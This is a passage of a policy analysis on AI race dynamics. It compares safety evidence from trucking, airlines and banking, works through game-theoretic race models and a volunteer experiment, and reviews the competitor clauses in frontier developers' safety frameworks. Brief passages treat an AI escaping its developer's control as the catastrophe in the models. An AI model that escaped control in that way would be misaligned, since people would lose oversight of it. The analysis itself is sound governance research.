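The evidence against newcomers is stronger in trucking. Congress loosened controls on entry in 1980, and for years afterwards a company could start carrying goods between states by registering with the government and buying insurance. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara used government safety reviews from September 1986 to April 1988 to compare companies by the date of their first certificate. The Volpe Center's *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), a report for the US trucking regulator, gives their results.

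| | Certified before July 1980 | July 1980 to 1984 | 1985 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Had an effective system to control drivers' hours | 37.0% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| Followed vehicle inspection procedures | 40.7% | 46.8% | 29.3% |
| Had a driver safety training programme | 33.7% | 32.0% | 17.4% |

The newest companies had 47% more crashes per mile than the oldest and were about half as likely to train drivers in safety. The training figures measure precautions directly, whereas a crash can also result from bad luck.

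Corsi and Fanara concluded that companies follow a "safety learning curve", improving as they gain experience. But they compared different companies at one time rather than following the same companies as they aged. Careless companies may have gone out of business, leaving safer ones in the older groups. If companies learn, today's newer AI developers should improve with time. If the careless ones fail instead, safety improves only after they have done whatever damage drives them out.

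Later studies by the Volpe Center confirmed some of these findings. One from 1995 found 0.505 crashes per million miles among companies in their first year and 0.411 among those over ten years old, but the researchers later found two errors in its method. A 1998 study found no steady decline in crashes with age, but serious violations of safety management rules fell from 128.8 per 1,000 drivers in the first year to 3.3 after eight years. In 2000 the centre rated 47.7% of companies registered for less than two years as deficient on accidents, compared with 23.7% of older ones.

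The evidence that new trucking companies break more safety rules is more consistent than the evidence that they crash more. Both may be unrepresentative, because officials reviewed only a small share of companies and, by the late 1990s, chose them partly for their bad records.

The entry of less safe trucking firms did not necessarily make the roads more dangerous overall. *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety* (1991) accounts for the fact that deregulation also changed routes and the distance trucks drove, and finds that deregulation did not worsen highway safety.

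Congress responded to the problem in 1999 by ordering the Department of Transportation to make new trucking companies show that they understand the safety rules. The resulting programme includes an audit of each new company. Cantor, Corsi and Grimm (2017), in *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program*, found that companies that had entered before the programme were still significantly safer than new entrants. Those older companies also had more experience, so the finding doesn't show that audits fail.

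About twice as many trucking companies enter each year as the programme's regulators can audit, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. New registrations averaged 17,000 a month in 2021, double the 2019 figure, and many of the newcomers owned a single truck. Preliminary figures in FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers* show crashes rising among companies that had entered since 2018.

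### Banking

Banking shows how competition can affect established companies. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley studied large American banks after states had loosened their limits on where banks could operate. A bank's charter, its licence to do business, is more valuable when rivals can't easily enter the market, and a bank that fails loses it. Keeley argued that competition had made charters less valuable and so given banks less reason to avoid failure.

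Suppose a bank's owners have $10 million of their own money in it, and its charter is worth another $40 million. They consider an investment with a 50% chance of gaining $20 million and a 50% chance of ruining the bank. The expected gain is $10 million and the expected loss is $25 million, so they refuse. If competition reduces the charter's value to $5 million, the expected loss falls to $7.5 million and the investment becomes attractive. Depositors have little reason to object because deposit insurance covers many of their losses.

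Keeley's data fitted this account. He estimated the value of a bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital as protection against losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors considered them safer.

In this account, established banks take more risks as competition grows because they have less to lose, even if they aren't copying a careless rival. A similar effect among AI developers would depend more on expected profits than on age. A young company with excellent prospects would protect them, while an old one that was losing its position might take risks to recover it.

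### How far these industries resemble AI

Airlines, trucking companies and banks faced closer supervision than most AI developers have. A new American airline needed two approvals before its first flight, one for its managers and finances and one for its aircraft, manuals and staff. The FAA had about 2,500 inspectors in 1996. By contrast, no official had to approve xAI's safety tests before it released Grok 4.

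The mixed results for new airlines may therefore reflect the effect of licensing. Approval keeps out some of the worst applicants, and inspections make it harder for the rest to skimp on safety. When the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978, passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half, according to Rose, though Savage attributes most of the improvement to larger planes with better engines. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5 between 1978 and 1985, yet accidents did not visibly rise.

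Trucking resembles AI more closely than aviation does in two ways. New trucking companies could enter the market without proving that they were safe, and a truck crash often injures other road users, just as AI misuse often harms people who are not customers. A plane crash kills the airline's own passengers and crew, which gives the airline stronger reasons to prevent one. Trucking also has the clearest evidence that newcomers take fewer precautions. But a company with one truck is very different from an AI developer that employs hundreds of specialists and must persuade large investors to fund it.

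The biggest difference between AI and these industries is in how harm is counted. Aviation officials record accidents under a common definition and divide them by the number of flights, and trucking officials can divide crashes by miles driven. Nobody has an equivalent count for AI that covers every developer and adjusts for how much people use each model. Even in aviation, researchers overwhelmingly agree that accident statistics reveal little about differences between individual airlines, according to *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*. Frontier AI developers are far fewer than airlines, and the worst harms their safety frameworks address have not yet happened, so a count of disasters would identify a careless developer only after a disaster had occurred.

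## What race models and experiments predict when a rival catches up

Frontier AI is too new to show reliably how careful companies respond when a less careful rival catches up, so researchers have studied the question with mathematical models and experiments with paid participants. A model can show which assumptions lead to a race to the bottom and which lead to restraint, but it can't prove what real companies will do.

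### How a shrinking lead lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less skilled team can win by taking fewer of them.

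Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

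Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety s, its lead in capability d, and the teams' enmity e. The follower has two options:

- **Let the leader win.** The leader succeeds with probability s, and its success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The follower has to make its own safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than d. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of almost s − d.

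The follower gains by overtaking if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), or s > d/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to d/e without being overtaken, but no higher. Choosing less safety would add risk without any benefit. So the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With an enmity of 0.6, the formula gives these results for a lead of 0.3 and a lead of 0.1:

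| | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.50 | 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.17 |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 83% |
| Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.17 × 0.4 = 0.07 |
| Follower's payoff if it overtakes | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07 |

The follower's two payoffs are equal in each column, which confirms that the leader has gone as far as it safely can. With a lead of 0.6 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

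The follower never wins in this example, but the leader still cuts its precautions because the follower could overtake it. A careful company might therefore lower its standards before a rival has released anything. The two teams want the same things and differ only in skill, so the model is about how close a rival is rather than how new or reckless it is.

The formula describes the safest of several stable outcomes. Because the follower loses anyway, it gives up nothing by choosing even less safety, and the leader would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety could settle anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The higher figure makes sense if both teams start careful and cut precautions gradually, since they would stop once overtaking was no longer worthwhile.

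### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. Skill mostly decides the race when the range is wide, but a team can win by taking risks when it is narrow. They also vary whether teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with an enmity of 0.6.

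| What teams know | Narrow range (0 to 1), 2 teams | Narrow range, 5 teams | Wide range (0 to 10), 2 teams | Wide range, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 58% | 75% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% | 5.9% | 13.9% |

When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. In the narrow range, the best team leads the second best by an average of 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. A newcomer changes the leader's behaviour only if it becomes the leader's closest rival, so a reckless company in fifth place has no effect.

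When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. Only teams with low capability then take big risks, and if five teams differ widely in capability, a low-capability team is unlikely to win.

Teams are safest when none of them knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell when cutting a precaution would win the race. In 2013 the researchers thought AI was close to this case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies now publish benchmark scores with almost every release, so the industry looks more like the case in which capabilities are public.

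These results depend on the assumptions that precautions slow a team down and that losing matters. If enmity is close to 0, even a small lead is enough for complete safety. The model also gives each team only one decision, so no team can promise to be careful as long as its rival is, or retaliate if its rival isn't.

### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

Choi and colleagues study when two companies release products that might be unsafe. Each company can release its product now or test it first and decide later. An immediate release shows whether the product is safe, but an unsafe one causes harm, and its maker pays part of the cost before withdrawing it. Testing catches some unsafe products without harming anyone. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

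The researchers call it a race to the bottom when both companies release immediately even though their combined profit would be highest if both waited.

Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and tests catch every unsafe product. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. A company that releases immediately and alone therefore loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55). A company that waits for test results avoids this loss.

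A head start is still worth something, but only if both products turn out to be safe, because otherwise there is no rival to share the market with. If the two risks are independent, both products are safe about 20% of the time. Keeping 90% of the market instead of half is then worth 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 on average to the first company, which is less than the 0.10 it would lose by releasing alone. But if its rival is also releasing now, the two companies share the market and each loses only 0.05, so releasing is worthwhile. Both companies may therefore wait, or both may rush because each fears missing out.

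If the two products have the same flaws, both are safe 45% of the time and neither is safe the rest of the time. The head start is then worth 0.18, and each company releases immediately whatever the other does.

| Market share the first company keeps | Independent risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 90% | Both wait or both rush | Both rush |

A race therefore becomes more likely when being first is worth more and when rival products have more flaws in common. AI products probably share flaws, because most modern language models are built with a small set of methods. A newcomer that copies a leader's methods makes their models even more similar.

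Competition can also make companies wait too long. Suppose two products with identical risks each have a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and the first company to release keeps 60% of the market. If both companies wait and test, each expects to earn 0.09. If one releases alone, it expects 0.04, while its rival learns from the result and expects 0.16. Neither wants to go first, even though their combined profit would be slightly higher if one did (0.20 instead of 0.18).

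This wait is "too long" only in terms of the companies' profits. Choi and colleagues find that when a disaster would greatly harm society, it is usually better for both companies to wait. In their main results, which set profits and liability equal, the companies first switch from rushing to waiting for each other as the chance that a product is unsafe rises. When that chance is higher still, both wait whether they compete or cooperate.

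Liability alone can't prevent this kind of race. If companies pay a suitable share of the harm they cause, the release date that maximizes their combined profit can also be best for society. But each company still gains by taking customers from the other. The researchers therefore suggest making a head start less valuable and rival products less alike, or regulating risky releases directly.

The model assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe product, but a developer can't withdraw open weights once it has released them. A developer that expected to pay for any harm should be more cautious about a release it can't undo.

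### When a leader lets its rival catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company developing AI at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Companies are "pacing" if they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and "racing" if they develop at full speed.

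Whether pacing can last depends on how the risk of disaster from racing compares with the extra profit from going faster. In one example, a company's profit grows at a rate of 2 as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate of 1 as its rival's advances. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of pacing, each company's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If only one speeds up, its profit grows faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The companies' behaviour changes when the risk, measured as a rate in the same units, crosses 0.5 or 1.

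| Risk of disaster from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not a strategy of always racing |

In the middle range, both companies would rather slow down together than race, but neither can make that happen alone. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Slowing down therefore makes sense for the leader only if it believes the rival will also slow down after catching up.

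A rival that catches up can therefore make the race safer, the opposite of the result in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Under the pacing strategy, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. This works only if the leader hasn't already moved too far ahead of safety research. Otherwise, it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so it keeps racing.

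The two models also differ on the effect of information about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive only if the rival reacts soon enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information adds danger because each team decides only once, and knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut safety. When companies make many decisions, the same information also helps them notice and punish a broken promise.

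In this model, faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. But the companies can't affect that progress, and the danger depends only on how capable the leading AI system is, so a newcomer with a weaker system and poor safeguards adds no risk. The model is therefore useful for studying development speed, but not for studying whether a less careful company leads others to do fewer tests or weaken their safeguards.

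### How much a race might add to the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors found that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. This assumes that a newcomer divides the existing resources rather than adding its own, which fits a newcomer that hires researchers away from established companies better than one that builds new data centres with new money. Their model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, has each company make a single, permanent choice.

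Gan instead gives every company its own computing power and tries to quantify the race. The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company, meaning a loss of control over AI or a similar failure, wipes out every company's potential gains. A company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

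| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

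All the companies in this model are equally capable, so its figures apply to a newcomer that has fully caught up. A third company raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but a fourth raises it by only 6, because by then the companies are already spending as much on capability as the model allows.

The companies race for two reasons. A company that speeds up increases the danger to all three but weighs only its own potential loss, and it improves its chance of winning the prize at its rivals' expense. Taking away the prize for speed would remove 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the difference. But if companies first had to take full account of the danger they create, then taking away the prize would remove only 39% of the difference. The average of the two figures is about 65%, and it would fall to 44% if the chance of catastrophe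 at full speed were 25% instead of 75%.

Gan also calculates that requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety would lower the chance that racing causes a catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further, but the companies respond by developing faster, raising the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 75%. A safety requirement can therefore lower the risk even if companies keep racing on speed.

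A single company that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. If the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each company has regardless of who wins, a little restraint by one company leads its rivals to slow down too, but if the prize is relatively small, they speed up.

The race model also predicts, unexpectedly, that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no company could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the 69-month pace. This doesn't show that releasing open weights is safe. Releasing a finished AI model's weights reveals only some of what its developer knows, and developers usually do it after a delay. The race model's catastrophe is also a failure of control, so the model leaves out misuse, which is the main worry about open weights.

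Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and 75% for three racing companies are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize, then set the reward for speed so that three companies would spend 50% of their computing power on capability. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule might slow companies that race this hard, but it isn't evidence that real companies do. The estimate also depends on the same assumptions. If takeoff at full speed took less than about 13 months, no reward for speed would produce the 50% figure.

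### An experiment with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race between two companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as one of the companies. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, and averaged 9.6 rounds.

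Players earned points in each round. The table shows what one player earned.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was further ahead at the end also won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

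These rules strongly reward being slightly less safe than a rival. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. Playing unsafe once would win the whole prize and raise the total to 110.4, barring a setback. Even if the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk, so the player expects about 99 points.

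Unsurprisingly, then, unsafe play was common in every group. After the first round, participants played unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but there was almost no difference. They had also predicted that participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect how often they played unsafe, but found no significant link. They added the 10% group after the first results differed from their model's predictions.

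Their main conclusions come from analyses they planned after seeing the data. Players tended to respond to unsafe play with unsafe play. If a player had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe as when the rival had played safe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. In a different analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

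The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. A simpler analysis that treated these situations alike found no clear sign that falling behind leads to unsafe play.

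The researchers also built a model in which players follow one of four simple strategies, such as starting safe and then copying the rival. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when choices are so random that the payoffs hardly affect them. We therefore can't infer much from the fit about why people played as they did.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people take more risks. A comparison group playing alone for the same rewards would help test this. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt many other people. The volunteers were competing for £2 and had no safety staff, customers or regulators to answer to. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, helped fund the work.

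Simulation games can include more of these details. Players typically take the roles of company and government leaders and react to unfolding events. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two co-authors published strategic lessons from games about AI races in the journal *Futures* in 2025. Such games help researchers discover moves that a simple model leaves out, such as a deal between a company and a government. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a race is, because the players have little at stake and the designers decide the available choices and their consequences.

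### Where the models agree, and what nobody has measured

In the models, a race generally becomes more dangerous as the reward for being first grows. But every model is built on the assumption that such a reward exists, so this result isn't evidence that the reward is large in the real AI industry. Adding competitors also usually increases risk in the models, at least when the newcomers are close to the leader.

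Race models disagree about what happens when a rival catches up. Armstrong and colleagues predict fewer precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh find that two equal companies can restrain each other. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about whether companies can watch each other and respond. Real companies can do both to some extent, since they see each other's releases but not always the AI models their rivals use internally. A less careful newcomer could therefore lead to fewer precautions or to mutual restraint, depending on whether its rivals expect it to slow down once it has caught up.

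In all of these models, the companies want the same things and differ at most in capability, so no newcomer starts out caring less about safety than an established rival. The models can explain how competition might lower everyone's standards, but they leave out other things a careless newcomer might do, such as persuading customers that testing is unnecessary.

Several important quantities also lack good estimates from the industry:

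| Quantity | What it would help to predict | What researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by dropping all precautions | How large a lead a company needs to stay safe | Partial figures, such as METR's three weeks of testing on GPT-5 |
| How much companies mind losing to a rival | How far a leader cuts its safety | Assumed values |
| Market share kept by the first company to release | Whether companies rush or wait | Assumed values |
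| Chance that rival models share a dangerous flaw | Whether one company's release is a good test of another's model | Assumed values |
| Share of dangerous models that tests catch | Whether waiting is worthwhile | Assumed values |
| Speed of safety research compared with AI development | Whether companies can agree to slow down | No common unit for the two |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of a lead on safety depends on how much time a team would save by dropping precautions. A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. If dropping every precaution would save four months, that lead counts as 2, and the leader can be completely safe however much it minds losing, which the model calls enmity. If it would save two years, the same lead counts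 as only 0.33. With an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety would then be 0.56, leaving a 44% chance of disaster.

The calculation also assumes that DeepSeek is the leader's closest rival. If another established developer is only a month or two behind, it affects the leader much more, and DeepSeek's distance from the frontier hardly matters.

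## Whether company standards have moved down or up

Several AI companies have written into their safety frameworks what they would do if a less careful rival caught up with them. Each revision has a date and often a stated reason. These rules are more direct evidence about a race to the bottom than a formal model or a game between volunteers, although a company can change a document without changing its practices.

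### Competitor clauses

When a company assesses a model's marginal risk, the result can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 1.0% in a world without AI, and a new model would raise it to 1.5%. Compared with that world, the model adds half a percentage point. If a rival's model has already raised the chance to 1.4%, the same model with the same safeguards adds only a tenth of a point.

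Competitor clauses use rivals' models as the baseline. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London found such comparisons in six frameworks, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not provide for lowering safeguards in response to a rival's release. The second version, from April 2025, allows this in a field such as biology if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI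 (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that another revision is coming.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version set a much lower bar, under which Anthropic might reduce its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. This clause lasted until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy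 in February 2026.

Google DeepMind did not mention competitors in its first framework, published in May 2024. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 with version 3.0, but that version does allow weaker security for a model if publicly available models with weaker security are nearly as capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) still lists version 3.0 as the current version.

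Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and all three include a comparison with what is already available in their risk assessments. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weights models. Amazon's wording is vaguer and may not cover rivals' models. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each help with the same attack, neither counts as critical, because the attacker could use the other.

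### Can a company judge its rivals well enough?

Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk if a rival's model already lacked protection, and OpenAI argued that a rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Biologists sometimes reason similarly that when several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories work under strict government oversight that AI developers don't have.

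To use a competitor clause properly, a company would have to establish three things: that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each is hard to establish.

Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required stronger protections. It would know much less about a rival's model, and the rival's published scores might be exaggerated or come from tests that aren't comparable.

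Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret for security reasons and a model's answers don't reveal them all. A company that overlooks a rival's hidden safeguards will think the rival is more careless than it is.

The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. But an attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or may be unable to run a large open model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. The argument that total risk stays the same is even weaker for the danger that an AI system escapes its developer's control. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

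The chance of a mistake grows with each step. A company with an independent 80% chance of being right about each of the three would have only a 51% chance of being right about all of them.

The first two steps are easier when the rival publishes its model's weights, because anyone can test the model and a downloaded copy has no outside filters. A company could therefore argue most convincingly for relaxing its safeguards by pointing to an open model, and most newer developers release open models. The third step remains difficult because many attackers may still prefer a convenient service to running a model themselves.

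### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues see two ways these clauses could lower standards, even with perfect information. One is a sudden race to the bottom, in which a single careless company effectively sets the standard for everyone.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this somewhat. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. Under OpenAI's rule, the two careful companies could drop to just above 3, but neither could go below the careless one and start another round of cuts. If the careless company's model is open, though, the rule requires very little, because almost any filter is more protective than none.

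The other danger is that risk rises gradually, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog failing to notice the water around it heating up. Suppose every company accepts a release that raises the total risk by no more than 10% above what existing models already allow. Ten successive releases could each pass that test and together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

A fixed baseline prevents this kind of drift, and some frameworks already use one to define their thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's lowest threshold for weapons of mass destruction compares it with a world without generative AI. A rival's release can't change either threshold. But a competitor clause reintroduces a moving baseline when the company decides how much protection a model above the threshold needs.

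### Has any company used a competitor clause?

There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has invoked its clause. OpenAI would have to announce it, and neither Williams and colleagues nor Gallagher mentions such an announcement. Gallagher's article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how four companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules.

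Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes the situation the company fears, in which one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others continue without strong ones. Anthropic writes that this "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro arguably gave OpenAI an opportunity to relax its own standards, since it roughly matched GPT-5 overall but lacked GPT-5's biological safeguards. However, OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation would have been hard to meet without proof that V4 Pro reached the High threshold in biology.

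Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with rivals' models as part of ordinary risk assessment, so a rival's release could lead one of them to rate a model as less dangerous without any public announcement.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The clearest downward change in any framework came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed a commitment that had been in the previous version. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

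In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Even a large laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it couldn't say with confidence that one had.
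- **Politics.** Governments had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little attention at the US federal level.
- **Requirements that one company can't meet.** The old policy might eventually have called for security against the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

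Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a fourth reason. Passing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not passed it. According to Gallagher, he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the explanation most focused on competition. According to Futurism, he told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

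Competition explains only part of this. Without competitors, the tests would still be ambiguous and Anthropic would still be unable to meet the highest security standard. But it could have waited for the tests to improve and for governments to help, which it was unwilling to do because of its competitors.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it moved stronger security, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, to the recommendations. It also began publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks from all its models, including some used only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because the model's marginal risk is low, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the risk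 report.

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
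| All that have or will soon have such a model can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| One has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the case of a close rival that can't make a strong safety argument. In that case Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. The second promise requires strong evidence about *all* close rivals, so one careless company with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from it. A newcomer that caught up completely could therefore affect Anthropic's conduct even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind were careful.

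Under both the old and new policies, Anthropic's requirements depend partly on what rivals do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The default matters most when the evidence about rivals is poor, as it will often be, and the old default favoured caution in those cases.

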